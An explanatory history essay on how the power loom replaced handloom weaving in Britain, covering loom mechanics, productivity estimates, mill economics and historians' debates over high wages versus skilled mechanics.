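# Power looms and the Luddites: how mechanised weaving changed skill, safety and the factory

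## Cloth-making at home before the power loom

A power loom is driven by water, steam or another source of power, whereas weavers worked older looms with their hands and feet. Edmund Cartwright, an English clergyman, patented one in 1785, and over the following decades cotton weaving in Britain moved from homes and small workshops into factories. During that change, from 1811 to 1817, groups of English workers broke machinery in the name of "Ned Ludd", a leader who probably never existed, and became known as Luddites. They came from several textile trades, though they are usually described as skilled weavers who smashed the looms that had taken their work.

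Handloom weavers who wove cotton lived mainly in Lancashire and nearby parts of Cheshire, with another large group around Glasgow. Framework knitters made stockings and lace on the stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine, in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. Croppers, mostly in the West Riding of Yorkshire, finished woollen cloth that others had woven by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy shears. The power loom took over the weavers' work, first in cotton.

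### From raw cotton to cloth

Plain woven cloth has two sets of threads. The warp runs lengthwise, stretched tight on the loom, and the weft crosses it, passing over one warp thread and under the next. Before machine spinning, it took more people to make the thread than to weave it.

Richard Guest (1823), in *Compendious History of the Cotton-Manufacture*, described how people in Lancashire prepared and spun cotton at home in the early eighteenth century. They beat the raw cotton, picked out the dirt and then carded it, which meant brushing it between two wire-toothed cards, each about a foot long, until the fibres all lay in one direction. The carder peeled off soft rolls less than an inch thick. The spinner used a hand-turned wheel to make these rolls into a roving, a coarse cord about as thick as a quill, and then spun the roving again to draw it out into weft. This took two passes because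 the rolls could not be drawn evenly into fine thread in one. The warp at that time was linen yarn from Germany, because hand-spun cotton was seldom strong enough.

The next step was warping, or laying the warp threads side by side at full length. The weaver Guest describes did this on pegs in a wall, one thread at a time, for a warp of twelve to twenty-five yards. The warping mill, a reel about six yards round and as tall as a man, came into the cotton trade around 1760 and could take a warp of a hundred yards or more. The weaver wound the warp onto the warp beam, a roller at the back of the loom. Then, with a helper, he passed every thread through its own loop of cord and between the teeth of a comb called the reed.

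Cotton warps also needed dressing. According to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article *Weaving* (1842), weavers brushed a flour or potato paste onto the threads to lay the loose fibres flat and strengthen the yarn. The paste dried hard and glassy, so they could dress only as much warp as they were about to weave, and then had to stop and dress the next stretch. (Damp air kept the paste supple, which is why many cotton weavers worked in cellars.)

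The cloth came off the loom "in the grey", meaning unbleached and undyed, and the merchant saw to the finishing.

### One cycle of the handloom

The handloom was a strong wooden frame, something like a four-post bedstead. The warp ran from the warp beam at the back to the cloth beam at the front, where the weaver rolled up the finished cloth. On the way it passed through two healds, hanging rows of looped cords. Every other thread went through one heald, and the rest went through the other. In front of the healds hung the batten, a swinging frame that held the reed. The shuttle was a small piece of wood, pointed at both ends and hollow in the middle to hold a bobbin of weft.

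Weaving plain cloth meant repeating these motions:

1. The foot presses a treadle. One heald rises and the other drops, and the two halves of the warp separate to leave a gap of about two inches, the shed.
2. The right hand jerks a cord, and the shuttle shoots through the shed to the other side, trailing weft behind it. One such passage is a pick.
3. The left hand pulls the batten forward, so that the reed packs the new thread against the cloth already woven. The batten swings back under its own weight.
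4. The foot presses the other treadle. The threads that were up go down, which locks the weft in place, and the shuttle can make its return trip.

The hard part was judging how much force to use for each movement. Too much pressure on the treadle strained the warp and broke threads. Too hard a jerk made the shuttle recoil and slackened the weft. The batten needed the same force every time, but its swing got shorter as the woven cloth built up in front of it, so a careful weaver stopped often to wind the cloth on. Guest thought that even the best weavers seldom made a perfectly even piece, because after a break of some hours they could not start again with quite the same blow. Even so, children soon learned to weave coarse plain cloth.

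Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, assumes that a good handloom weaver made 100 picks a minute while the shuttle was moving. Using later studies of handlooms, he estimates that it moved for only about 65 per cent of working time, with the rest spent setting up and mending broken threads. That gives an effective pick rate, averaged over the whole working day, of 65 a minute. Guest's figures from 1823 give nearly the same rate. He reported that a very good weaver could make two 24-yard pieces of shirting a week at 105 picks to the inch, which is about 64 picks a minute over the 47.5-hour week that Allen assumes.

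The cord in the second step was an eighteenth-century improvement. Earlier weavers threw the shuttle with one hand and caught it with the other, so their reach limited the width of the cloth. Anything over about 36 inches took two men, one on each side of the loom. John Kay of Bury patented the flying shuttle in 1733 (Guest dates it to 1738). He extended the batten by a foot on each side and fitted a sliding block, the picker, at each end, with cords running to a handle. According to the Colne Valley Museum, the weaver flicked the wrist one way to send the shuttle across and the other way to send it back.

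With Kay's flying shuttle, one person could weave the widest cloth, and both Guest and the *Britannica* article report that output nearly doubled. Cotton weavers made little use of it until about 1760, when Kay's son Robert added the drop box. This let a weaver switch between three shuttles carrying different colours without lifting them in and out by hand. The weaver still supplied all the loom's power.

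### Who owned the yarn and who owned the loom

Some home weavers bought yarn, wove it and sold the cloth, while others wove materials that an employer gave out. Daniels (1920), in *The Early English Cotton Industry*, argued that Manchester merchants began giving out materials before 1740, the date Guest proposed. An Act of 1702 already punished workers who embezzled materials that employers had given out, and it covered the cotton trade and the trade in fustian, a cloth of linen warp and cotton weft. Daniels concluded that by the middle of the eighteenth century the fustian weavers were certainly "the workpeople of capitalist employers", and that many of them had probably been so for a long time.

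Historians call this arrangement the putting-out system. The merchant or manufacturer owned the yarn throughout. He, or an agent called a putter-out, handed it to the weaver and paid an agreed price for each finished piece. The weaver normally housed the loom. Weavers also owned or rented their looms, as William Turner says of East Lancashire in *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*.

Guest gives an example of piece payment from about 1760. A weaver received 36 shillings for a piece containing twelve pounds of fairly fine weft, which took about fourteen days to weave. He kept 18 shillings and gave the other 18 to the spinner, who passed on 9 to whoever had done the carding and roving. So the weaver was a subcontractor as well as a worker. When spinners were scarce, they charged more than the master allowed for spinning, and the weaver had to make up the difference. An eighteenth-century writer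 whom Daniels quotes says that weavers in this position "durst not complain", for fear that their looms would stand idle.

In *Autobiography of a Weaver* (1849), Samuel Bamford recalled helping his uncle, as a boy, carry finished handkerchiefs from Middleton to a warehouse in nearby Manchester. They would probably find half a dozen others waiting on the landing. The putter-out checked each piece for faults, length and weight. He cautioned weavers for small faults and gave no more work to those who were often at fault. Sometimes the next warp or weft was not ready, and they waited in a public house until after dinner.

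Bamford recalled all this as friendly and fair, and said that bullying and arbitrary deductions came later. But he was writing some fifty years later, and the writer in Daniels describes masters who, well before Bamford was born, reserved the right to dock pay for bad work. Bamford also admits that older weavers already thought the masters had grown proud. They said that in their youth a master whose yarn was late might take the weaver home to dinner.

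### Family labour, hours and slack times

William Radcliffe's *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828) describes his childhood in a weaving family in the township of Mellor, south-east of Manchester. His mother taught him to card and spin cotton and to wind weft for his father and elder brothers, and he moved to a loom once he was big enough. Radcliffe says it took six to eight people to prepare and spin the yarn for one weaver, while Guest's figure is three. The estimates are closer than they look because Guest counted only adults and only weft, while Radcliffe counted all the yarn and everyone from the age of seven to eighty.

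Machines later took over carding and spinning, but weavers still needed helpers. The *Britannica* article quotes an official who visited a weaver of shalloon, a worsted cloth, in the 1830s. The man was at the loom, a boy of ten was winding bobbins, and the man's wife stood at his elbow picking over the cloth. The pay counted as the man's earnings, although the piece "was really the work of a family".

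Women and children also wove. Guest estimated that making 100 pieces of shirting a week would take at least 125 handlooms, or less than one piece per loom, though a very good male weaver made two. He attributed the difference to sickness, to the many women weavers who also cooked, washed and cleaned, and to the children, who could not keep up with a grown man. Guest greatly admired the steam loom and may have underestimated the handloom's average output. Even so, his estimate is a good reason not to treat a skilled man working at full speed as the typical weaver.

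Home weavers had no overseer and could start late or stop to dig the garden. Allen assumes a five-day week, because weavers took off both Sunday and "Saint Monday", and an eleven-hour day with an hour and a half for meals. These figures come from a general study of English working time, not from weavers' own records, so they are a reasonable guess at best. The freedom also had limits, since weavers earned nothing on an idle Monday and tended to have to rush at the end of the week to finish the piece.

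Weavers also could not work without yarn, and the merchant decided who got it. *Letters on the Cloth Districts of Yorkshire*, from 1849–50, records complaints from woollen manufacturers and their workers at Huddersfield. The manufacturers said that home workers were slow and missed deadlines, and the workers said that manufacturers gave out work arbitrarily.

Radcliffe says that in 1770 his township had fifty to sixty farmers, and that all but six or seven relied partly on spinning or weaving to pay the rent. Daniels looked at the wider evidence and found that only a fairly small share of Lancashire textile workers also farmed. The rest could not fall back on the land, and went hungry when trade slumped. Bamford describes the 1790s, when war and bank failures stopped trade and left the weaver with "his loom without work, the provision shop without credit". Milder slumps were common too. In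 the 1750s Manchester's weavers of smallwares (tapes and similar narrow goods) complained that their trade was so overcrowded that some men laboured outdoors in summer and came back to the loom in winter on any terms they could get.

Weavers and masters were fighting over pay long before the power loom. In 1758 thousands of weavers of checked cloth around Manchester stopped work for several weeks. They were paid by the piece, so a longer piece at the old price was a pay cut. One of their demands was a standard length for a piece, with pay in proportion if the length differed. The employers made them give up their common fund, and in 1759 a court fined eighteen of them a shilling each for combining to raise wages.

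### The yarn boom

Around 1760 the trade was short of thread. Guest says that weavers often walked three or four miles in a morning, visiting as many as six spinners, to gather enough weft for the afternoon. A weaver in a hurry brought the spinner a new ribbon or gown.

Three inventions ended the yarn shortage. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, patented in 1770, let one person spin many threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out the cotton between rollers and made yarn strong enough for warps, so weavers could stop using linen and make cloth entirely of cotton. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of both and spun very fine yarn. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, about 2,000 with the mule of 1780 and about 300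 with the power-assisted mules of 1795.

Cheap yarn made cloth cheap, and people at home and abroad bought far more of it. Weaving had hardly changed since the flying shuttle, so making more cloth required more handloom weavers. Merchants competed for them, and for some years weavers earned well above a labourer's wage. A plain cotton loom cost little and fitted in a house, and the basics of using it did not take long to learn. Men, women and children took up weaving, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that many had been spinners.

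Where Radcliffe lived, people did not move straight from spinning to weaving. He says that between 1770 and 1788 families put nearly all their hand-wheels into storage, while the number of looms stayed the same or fell. Families with access to the new machines earned three or four times as much as before, but the others lost about as much as those families gained, and the parish had to spend substantial sums on poor relief for the first time.

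The great expansion came between 1788 and 1803. Radcliffe called this the golden age of the trade, and as a manufacturer who had started out selling ready-prepared warps, he was well placed to benefit from it. When the old loom-shops were full, people added windows to barns and cart-houses and put looms in them. When there were no more barns to convert, they built new cottages with loom-shops attached, and weavers filled them at once.

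## How the power loom worked and what it left for people to do

In the 1790s, while weavers were filling new cottages with handlooms, a few inventors were already trying to drive looms by water or steam. Their machines kept the handloom's two beams, healds, reed and flying shuttle, and wove plain cloth by the same motions in the same order, but a waterwheel or steam engine moved the parts.

### One cycle of the power loom

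Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, patented a loom in 1822 that mills came to use widely. A leather belt brought power from the mill's engine to the loom's driving shaft, and a flywheel kept the shaft turning smoothly. Gears connected the driving shaft to a second shaft, the tappet shaft, which carried cams (shaped projections that push a lever as they come round). The driving shaft turned once for every pick. The tappet shaft turned at half that speed, because each treadle went down, and each side of the loom threw the shuttle, only on every other pick.

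One pick went like this:

1. A cam on the tappet shaft presses down a treadle, as the weaver's foot used to. The healds move and the shed opens. (Roberts hung four healds instead of two, so that neighbouring threads would not rub.)
2. A roller on the tappet shaft strikes a lever at one side of the loom. The lever jerks the picker, which drives the shuttle through the shed. On the next pick a lever on the other side sends it back.
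3. Cranks on the driving shaft swing the batten forward, and the reed packs the new thread against the cloth. The same cranks carry the batten back.
4. The warp beam lets off a little more warp. No shaft drives it. The pull of the cloth turns it, against the drag of a weighted rope wound twice round a pulley on the beam, and this drag keeps the warp tight.
5. A ratchet and gears turn the cloth beam slightly and wind up the new cloth.

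A handloom weaver had to stop to let off warp and wind on cloth. The power loom did both as it ran, so the edge of the cloth stayed in the same place and the batten always swung the same distance. Guest, in *The Steam Loom*, part of his 1823 history, wrote that the batten gave "a steady, certain blow" from one end of the piece to the other. He said manufacturers who employed hand weavers could see at once that their weavers' cloth was less even. Guest was an enthusiast, but his claim is easy to believe given how the loom worked.

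The worst fault was a shuttle stopping halfway across the loom. The reed then drove it into the warp and could break hundreds of threads, which weavers called a smash. To prevent smashes, loom-makers fitted a lever in the box where the shuttle landed. If the shuttle did not arrive and press the lever, the loom stopped. An inventor named Gorton had patented such a device, the protector, in 1791.

### What the weaver still did

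A power loom could weave without help until the shuttle ran out of thread or a thread broke. Then somebody had to refill the shuttle or mend the thread and restart the loom.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, estimated how often each of these jobs had to be done and how long it took. His figures are for American mills weaving coarse cotton, and the dates in the last column are also American. The figures are rough because he drew them from trade manuals, manufacturers' accounts and timings on old looms in museums. British looms would have differed somewhat.

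| Job | How often | Time each | Later device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap an empty shuttle for a full one | Every 960 picks | 12 seconds, plus any turning back | Northrop loom, from 1895 |
| Put a new bobbin in the spare shuttle | Every 960 picks | 9 seconds, loom running | Northrop loom, from 1895 |
| Adjust the tension of the warp | Every 960 picks | 9 seconds, loom running | Automatic let-off, 1835 |
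| Move the temples, which hold the cloth out to its full width | Every 6 inches of cloth | 30 seconds | Self-acting temple, 1825 |
| Mend broken weft | Every 3,600 picks | 12 seconds, plus any turning back | Weft fork, 1870s (stopped the loom only) |
| Mend a broken warp thread | Every 6,000 picks | 1 minute | Warp stop motion, rare on coarse cloth before 1900 (stopped the loom only) |
| Repair a smash | Every 750,000 picks | 50 minutes, with helpers | Protector, 1814 (made smashes rarer) |
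| Take off finished cloth, and odd jobs | Every 108,000 picks | 10 minutes | None |
| Fit a new warp | Every 240 yards, up to 1836 | 1 hour | Warp-tying machine, after 1904 |

A mill at Lowell, Massachusetts, ran its looms at 130 picks a minute in 1835. At that speed a shuttle ran empty after a little over seven minutes. The weaver stopped the loom, put in a full shuttle and restarted it, then reloaded the empty one while the loom ran. The weft broke about once every 28 minutes of running and a warp thread about once every 46. A weaver with two looms had twice as many stoppages, and sometimes both looms stopped at once.

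Weavers spent much of the rest of their time watching the loom. When the weft broke or ran out, early power looms kept running without it. The weaver then had to turn the loom back, possibly by hundreds of picks, before weaving again. A broken warp thread left a gap that ran down the cloth until somebody saw it. Yarn broke more often when the air was too dry or the spinning was poor, and shuttles sometimes flew out of the loom.

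The weft fork stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. The thread normally tilted this small fork at each pick, and if there was no thread to tilt it, the fork tripped a catch. A person still had to find the end of the thread and restart the loom. British inventors produced versions of the fork in the early 1830s, though Bessen finds that most American mills did without it until the 1870s.

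The Northrop loom pushed a fresh bobbin into the shuttle without stopping. American mills began using it in 1895, but in 1899 it made up only about 6.5 per cent of their looms. So while the power loom was displacing the handloom in Britain, workers changed every shuttle by hand. Bessen found that inventors worked during the century on every part of the weaver's job except taking off the finished cloth and cleaning.

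### Cartwright's loom and the problem of dressing

Edmund Cartwright came to the power loom knowing nothing about weaving. Guest reprints his account of how it began. At Matlock in Derbyshire, in the summer of 1784, he fell into conversation with some men from Manchester. One of them said that when Arkwright's patent expired, mills would spin more cotton than anyone could be found to weave. Cartwright answered that Arkwright had better invent a weaving mill. The Manchester men all thought this impossible, and he replied that a machine in London could already play chess, which was surely harder. (The chess machine was a hoax.)

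Cartwright reasoned that plain weaving had only three successive movements, and he hired a carpenter and a smith to build a machine that made them. The warp stood upright, and the reed came down with a force of at least 56 pounds. He said the springs that threw the shuttle were strong enough to have thrown a rocket. Two powerful men could work the machine, but only slowly and for a short time. He patented it in April 1785 and only afterwards went to see how other people wove.

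Cartwright was astonished at how easily handloom weavers worked. He laid the warp flat, as they did, and by 1787 had a loom whose general plan later makers kept. He also tried to make the machine do nearly everything, including pasting its own warp and stopping whenever a thread broke, which was too much for the engineering of the time. Allen puts his spending at about £30,000. He ran a mill of twenty looms, driven first by a bull and later by a steam engine, but never made the business pay. A larger Manchester mill built under his licence burned down before anyone could tell whether it would succeed.

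One of the main obstacles was dressing the warp with flour paste. The early power looms had to stop for this, as handlooms did, and a man stood by each loom to do it. A mill owner who bought an expensive machine therefore still paid one worker per loom. Guest adds that the yarn of about 1790 was not good enough for the machine either.

William Radcliffe, the weaver's son from Mellor, was by then a manufacturer at Stockport, and he set out to solve the dressing problem. In January 1802 he shut himself up in his mill with weavers, joiners and turners, and they experimented for two years. Many of the ideas came from Thomas Johnson, a young weaver whom the others nicknamed "the conjuror". Radcliffe and his partner took out the patents in Johnson's name in 1803 and 1804, and paid him £50.

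Their dressing machine treated the whole warp before it reached the loom. Workers first wound the yarn onto bobbins, passing it through water to toughen it, and then wound the threads side by side onto a beam. The warp ran from this beam through a trough of flour paste and between two rollers that squeezed out the excess. Brushes smoothed the loose fibres down along the thread, and fans and steam-heated cylinders dried it. The finished warp wound onto a second beam, which went straight into the loom.

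The loom could now run until something broke or ran out. Guest wrote that before the dressing machine each power loom had needed its own weaver, but by 1823 a boy or girl of fourteen or fifteen could manage two. Allen also counts two looms to a weaver, but says the weaver had an assistant. Other workers in the mill now did the dressing, for many looms at a time.

### Faster looms, 1803 to 1860

William Horrocks, also of Stockport, began working on power looms in 1795 and had about fifty running by 1800. Earlier Scottish designs drove the main parts with cams, but Horrocks used a crank, which both pushes a part forward and pulls it back. He patented his loom in 1803, and Allen calls it the first to move from experiment to commercial use.

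Horrocks's loom was slower than a good handloom weaver, who averaged 65 picks a minute. Allen gives the loom an effective rate of 35, and thinks it probably made 52 while it was running. But it ran for longer each day, and with the dressing machine one weaver could tend two looms. Over the next two decades manufacturers brought the design up to about 65 picks a minute, and moved from coarse calicoes to medium cloths. Guest reports that by 1823 power looms mostly wove shirtings and cloth for printing, but some were making silks, worsteds and fine woollens.

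Roberts's loom of 1822 had a cast-iron frame, with each side made in one piece and the joints machined to fit accurately. It was reliable and easy to adjust, and it reached about 76 picks a minute. In 1828 William Dickinson of Blackburn introduced the over-pick loom, in which the arm that drove the shuttle worked from above. This became the standard British design, and by 1836 looms were making about 100 effective picks a minute.

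William Kenworthy and James Bullough, also of Blackburn, improved the loom again in 1842. They gripped the edges of the cloth with a roller temple, which the weaver did not have to keep moving, and combined the weft fork with a brake, so that the loom stopped quickly when the weft failed. The loom ran faster and stood idle for less of the day, and its effective rate rose to about 130. By 1860 further improvements had raised it to 200.

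Allen takes these rates from a 1977 thesis by the economic historian John Lyons, who reconstructed the best equipment available in each year. Many mills must have kept using older, slower looms.

### A piece of printer's cloth

Printer's cloth was a plain cotton that calico printers bought to print patterns on. Allen uses it as his standard because many firms made it to the same specification. A piece was 29 yards long and 28 inches wide, with 84 weft threads to the inch. The number of picks is therefore 29 × 36 × 84, or 87,696, and the shuttle laid nearly 39 miles of thread. Dividing the picks by the effective pick rate gives the time on one loom:

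| Loom | Effective picks a minute | Hours for one piece |
|---|---|---|
| Good handloom weaver | 65 | 22.5 |
| Horrocks, 1803 | 35 | 41.8 |
| Improved Horrocks type, by about 1820 | 65 | 22.5 |
| Roberts, 1822 | 76 | 19.2 |
| Over-pick looms, by 1836 | 100 | 14.6 |
| Kenworthy and Bullough, 1842 | 130 | 11.2 |
| Best looms of 1860 | 200 | 7.3 |

The 1803 row is only for comparison, since Horrocks's first looms wove coarser cloth than this. For almost twenty years after his patent, a power loom was at best about as fast as a good handloom weaver. By 1860 the best looms were slightly more than three times as fast, counting stoppages for both.

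At Bessen's estimated rates, weaving a piece of 87,696 picks would have involved roughly 90 shuttle changes, 24 weft breaks and 15 warp breaks. Printer's cloth was narrower and finer than the cloth his looms wove, so each bobbin of weft would have lasted for more picks and the shuttle would have needed changing less often.

Allen's working paper mistakenly gives a good handloom weaver's output of this cloth as "61.26 yards per day". That is a week's output, a little over two pieces. At 65 picks a minute, Allen's working week of 47.5 hours comes to 185,250 picks, which at 84 picks to the inch makes 61.26 yards. Allen's annual figure of 3,062.5 yards agrees, because it equals fifty such weeks. The daily figure would make the handloom five times as productive as it was.

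### How much more did a power-loom weaver make?

The economic historian David Landes put the power loom's advantage over the handloom at 7.5 to 1 by the mid-1820s, and other writers have often repeated the figure. The pick rates suggest a much smaller advantage. Roberts's loom made 76 effective picks a minute against the hand weaver's 65, so a weaver running two of these looms made 2.3 times as much cloth in an hour as a hand weaver.

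Factory hours were also longer. Allen puts the factory day at 12 to 14 hours, or 72 to 84 hours over six days, compared with 47.5 hours a week for his hand weaver. The longer week raises the power loom's weekly advantage to between 3.5 and 4.1 to 1. To reach a ratio of 7.5, each of the two looms would have had to average about 160 picks a minute in a 72-hour week, or 138 in an 84-hour week, and even the looms of 1842 ran at only 130.

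The number seems to come from a table that Edward Baines printed in his 1835 history of the cotton manufacture. A manufacturer he does not name supplied it. The table compares young power-loom weavers with "a very good hand weaver", who made two 24-yard pieces of shirting a week at 100 picks to the inch. The last column here, which is not in Baines's table, shows how fast each loom must have worked, on average, to produce that much cloth in a 72-hour week.

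| Year | Looms per weaver | Pieces a week | Ratio to the hand weaver | Implied picks a minute per loom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 70 |
| 1826 | 2 | 12; "some" made 15 | 6; 7.5 | 120; 150 |
| 1833 | 4, with a girl of about 12 helping | 18; "some" made 20 | 9; 10 | 90; 100 |

The ratio of 7.5 to 1 compares the output of the fastest power-loom weavers of 1826 with that of a very good hand weaver. The ordinary ratio for that year is 6 to 1, and even that looks too high. The seven pieces for 1823 match Guest's count and imply a loom speed close to Allen's. The 1833 figures also fit well, with Allen's rate reaching 100 by 1836. But the 1826 figures would mean that looms sped up by at least 70 per cent in three years and had slowed down again by 1833. The manufacturer may have been describing an unusually fast mill or unusually long hours. Either way, the 1826 figures are a poor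 basis for a general claim, and about 4 to 1 is a better estimate for the mid-1820s.

Comparing whole workforces also gives a ratio of about 7. Guest described a factory where 125 people, most of them under twenty, wove 700 pieces a week on 200 power looms, or 5.6 pieces each. His estimate for handlooms, which counts women and children as well as men, comes to only 0.8 of a piece per loom a week. The ratio was therefore already 7 to 1 in 1823. This is a fair answer to a different question, since much of the gap comes from handlooms standing idle while their owners did other work. It also compares everyone in the factory with a count of handlooms, leaving out the relatives who wound bobbins for the handloom weavers.

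Bessen's American figures avoid the problem of hours because they are for output per hour of weaving. At Waltham, Massachusetts, in 1819, a weaver tending just under two power looms on average made 2.6 times as much as a handloom weaver. At Lowell in 1835 the ratio was nearly 5 to 1. But Bessen assumes a much slower hand weaver than Allen does, working at 50 picks a minute for 80 per cent of the time, which is effectively 40 picks a minute. With Allen's figure of 65, the Lowell ratio falls to a little under 3 to 1. By 1902 American weavers, each tending seven or eight looms, made more than 25 times as much per hour as Bessen's hand weaver.

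## When power weaving became cheaper than hand weaving

Horrocks's loom of 1803 was about half as fast as a good handloom weaver. Allen thinks it could still be profitable because mills ran longer hours, used the dressing machine, and hired women to tend the looms for less than handloom weavers earned.

In a 72-hour week, one power loom at 35 picks a minute made about 151,000 picks. A good hand weaver made 185,000 in his shorter week, so longer hours alone did not make up for the slow loom. Two looms made 302,000 picks, about 1.6 times the hand weaver's output, and the mill paid only one weaver to run them. Allen puts her wage at 11s. a week in 1818.

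A mill owner saved on weavers but had to pay for a building, an engine, looms, coal and a permanent staff. A merchant who put out yarn needed almost none of these. Whether the saving covered the extra expense depended on how fast the power looms ran and how much hand weavers were earning.

### A mill of a hundred looms

To work this out, Allen used the costs of a model mill from Lyons's thesis, which also gave him his loom speeds. Lyons had reconstructed the mill from firms' accounts and trade manuals for each year from 1815 to 1852. It had a steam engine of ten horsepower, the smallest size that made economic sense, which could drive 100 looms. The looms cost £1,650 and another £202 to install. The building cost £1,400, the engine £750 and the shafting £275. Four dressing machines cost £200, and the other machines for preparing the warp and weft about £79. (These items add up to £4,556,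 though Allen gives the total as £4,531.)

Allen then asked what return the mill would have earned at the average prices of 1800–14, with looms of different speeds. The return is the value of r that solves this equation:

K = Σ (pq − costs) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1 to 10

K is the cost of building the mill, p is the price of a piece of printer's cloth, and q is the number of pieces the mill makes in a year. The costs are a year's spending on yarn, coal, flour, wages, overheads and interest on working capital. The letter t stands for the year, and Allen looks ten years ahead because most of the money went on machinery. Dividing by (1 + r)^t gives less weight to money that comes in later.

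He assumes investors wanted a return of 10 to 15 per cent, since other historians have found profits of about 13 per cent in cotton and 14 per cent in wool. A 15 per cent return on a mill costing £4,531 requires a surplus of about £900 a year for ten years.

Speed mattered because many costs stayed the same however much the looms made. A piece sold for 279d. and contained 189d. worth of yarn, which left 90d. for everything else. At 35 picks a minute and 72 hours a week, a weaver with one loom made 1.7 pieces a week, so a weekly wage of 11s. came to about 77d. a piece. With two looms it came to 38d., and the dressing machine added less than 5d. a piece in wages. At 100 picks a minute, the speed of 1836, the wage of a weaver with two looms would have been 13d. a piece.

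With dressing machines, the model mill earned a return of 15 per cent if its looms averaged 38 picks a minute, and 10 per cent at 36. At 30 picks the return was minus 11 per cent, and at 25 the mill did not cover its running costs. Without dressing machines, it did not cover its running costs at 35 picks, and at 39 the return was still minus 32 per cent.

Horrocks's loom went into commercial use with the dressing machine at 35 picks a minute, and Allen takes the close match with his model as evidence that the model is right. The evidence would be stronger if Horrocks's first looms had woven printer's cloth, but they wove coarse calico. Still, Horrocks's firm ran without a break until 1814, which suggests that it at least covered its costs. Few others followed, and Allen notes that those who did were mainly engineers trying out new designs.

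### What if hand weavers had earned less?

The price of cloth had to cover the yarn, the merchant's costs and the hand weaver's pay. During the yarn boom weavers were scarce and well paid, so cloth was expensive, and a mill could sell its own cloth at the same high price. Allen calculated that if hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, the price of a piece would have fallen from 279d. to 249d. For a weaver making just over two pieces a week, that difference of 30d. per piece comes to about 5s. in weekly pay.

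At the lower price, looms would have had to average about 64 picks a minute to break even, or about 80 without the dressing machine. They reached 64 in about 1820 and 80 only after Roberts's loom of 1822.

Allen concludes that hand weavers' high pay led to the power loom, which then drove their pay down. Cheap yarn had increased demand for weavers and raised their pay, so it was worth running even a slow and imperfect power loom. Manufacturers could improve the loom while it earned money. The better looms then cut the price of cloth, and hand weavers' pay fell with it. Without the boom, somebody would have had to pay for nearly twenty years of experiments before selling any cloth at a profit. Allen doubts that anyone would have, and thinks the power loom might never have been invented.

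He revised the calculation in 2017. This time he compared the price of hand-woven cloth with the cost of making a piece on a power loom, including 15 per cent a year on capital and 10 per cent for wear. He also lowered his estimate of what weavers earned before the boom.

| | 2016 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1800–14 | 1800–17 |
| Price of a piece | 279d. | 300d. |
| Speed needed, with dressing machine | 36 to 38 picks a minute | 33 |
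| Weavers' pay without the boom | Same as a building labourer | 70 per cent of a building labourer's |
| Price of a piece without the boom | 249d. | 245d. |
| Speed needed without the boom, with dressing machine | 64 | 70 |
| Speed needed without the boom or the dressing machine | 80 | 80 |

Without the boom, the loom would have had to be roughly twice as fast in both versions. The exact speeds are less reliable because they describe one cloth and one kind of mill. Lyons's figures begin in 1815, so Allen had to project many of them back to the years when Horrocks worked. Allen's costs also do not include a separate wage for the assistant who he says helped each weaver.

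A more serious problem with the comparison is that Allen lowers the hand weavers' pay but leaves the mill's wages unchanged. If hand weaving had paid less, women would probably have worked in the mill for less too, and a somewhat slower loom could have broken even.

High pay does not explain the first attempts at power weaving either. Allen finds that hand weavers earned about as much as labourers in the late 1780s, when Cartwright was already spending a fortune on his loom. He was responding to a shortage of weavers that the Manchester men expected but that had not yet raised wages much.

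### The test case of Ulster linen

Allen tests his argument on the linen weavers of Ulster, in the north of Ireland. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. Linen yarn stretches less than cotton, so loom-makers added a vibrating roller to reduce the strain on it and made the loom sturdier. Yet in the 1840s Ulster's weavers still made linen by hand. Manufacturers there had access to the same equipment and information as those in Britain, and Allen argues that the important difference was Ireland's lower wages.

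The Famine of the 1840s killed many people and drove many others to emigrate. Labour became scarcer, wages rose in the 1850s, and power weaving spread quickly. William Charley gave the same explanation in an 1862 book on Irish flax. As long as a man would weave for a shilling a day, he wrote, "it was felt no power-loom could work much, if at all cheaper".

This is good evidence that wages affected when manufacturers bought power looms, but the looms of the 1850s were also much faster than those of the 1830s. Allen also acknowledges research by the historian Kevin James, who found that power looms spread slowly through Ulster even after the Famine because they needed further technical changes. James (2006) also wrote a book about the rural weavers of mid-Antrim, where hand weaving persisted.

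Allen overstates his case when he adds that cheap labour made it unprofitable to mechanise spinning in Ulster. James Kay of Preston invented a way of spinning flax wet in 1825, and several Ulster mills were using it within a few years. The Open University's *The Belfast linen industry* counts 62 mills with 19,000 workers by 1850, before the rise in wages that Allen describes. Evidently, mill owners would adopt a machine that saved enough labour even when wages were low.

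### High wages or skilled mechanics?

Allen has made a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution as a whole. In his view, Britain had expensive labour and cheap coal, so labour-saving machines were profitable there first. Other economic historians think the supply of skilled mechanics mattered more.

Mokyr (2021), in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, argues that Britain led because it had more and better engineers, millwrights and instrument-makers than other countries. He estimates that these workers made up only about 2 per cent of the workforce, and credits apprenticeship with training them. Earlier inventors often had sound ideas that nobody could build well enough. Mokyr's main evidence is that manufacturers across Europe hired British mechanics to set up and run their machines, and that some did so before the Industrial Revolution.

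Cartwright's plans for a power loom were too ambitious for the engineering of the 1780s, but in the 1820s Roberts could make an iron frame with accurate joints.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared the 41 counties of England to find out why some had a much larger share of men working in textiles in 1831 than others. For each county they used labourers' wages in the 1760s and an estimate of the number of skilled mechanics in the 1790s. There was no direct count of mechanics, so they based the estimate on the trades of men aged sixty and over in the 1851 census, most of whom had started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

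Low wages, plentiful mechanics and toolmakers, and good access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation in textile share between counties. A county with wages 1 per cent higher had a textile share about 6 per cent smaller. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. Because new mills might have attracted the mechanics, the researchers also estimated the earlier supply of skill from the cost of a watchmaker's apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, and the results hardly changed.

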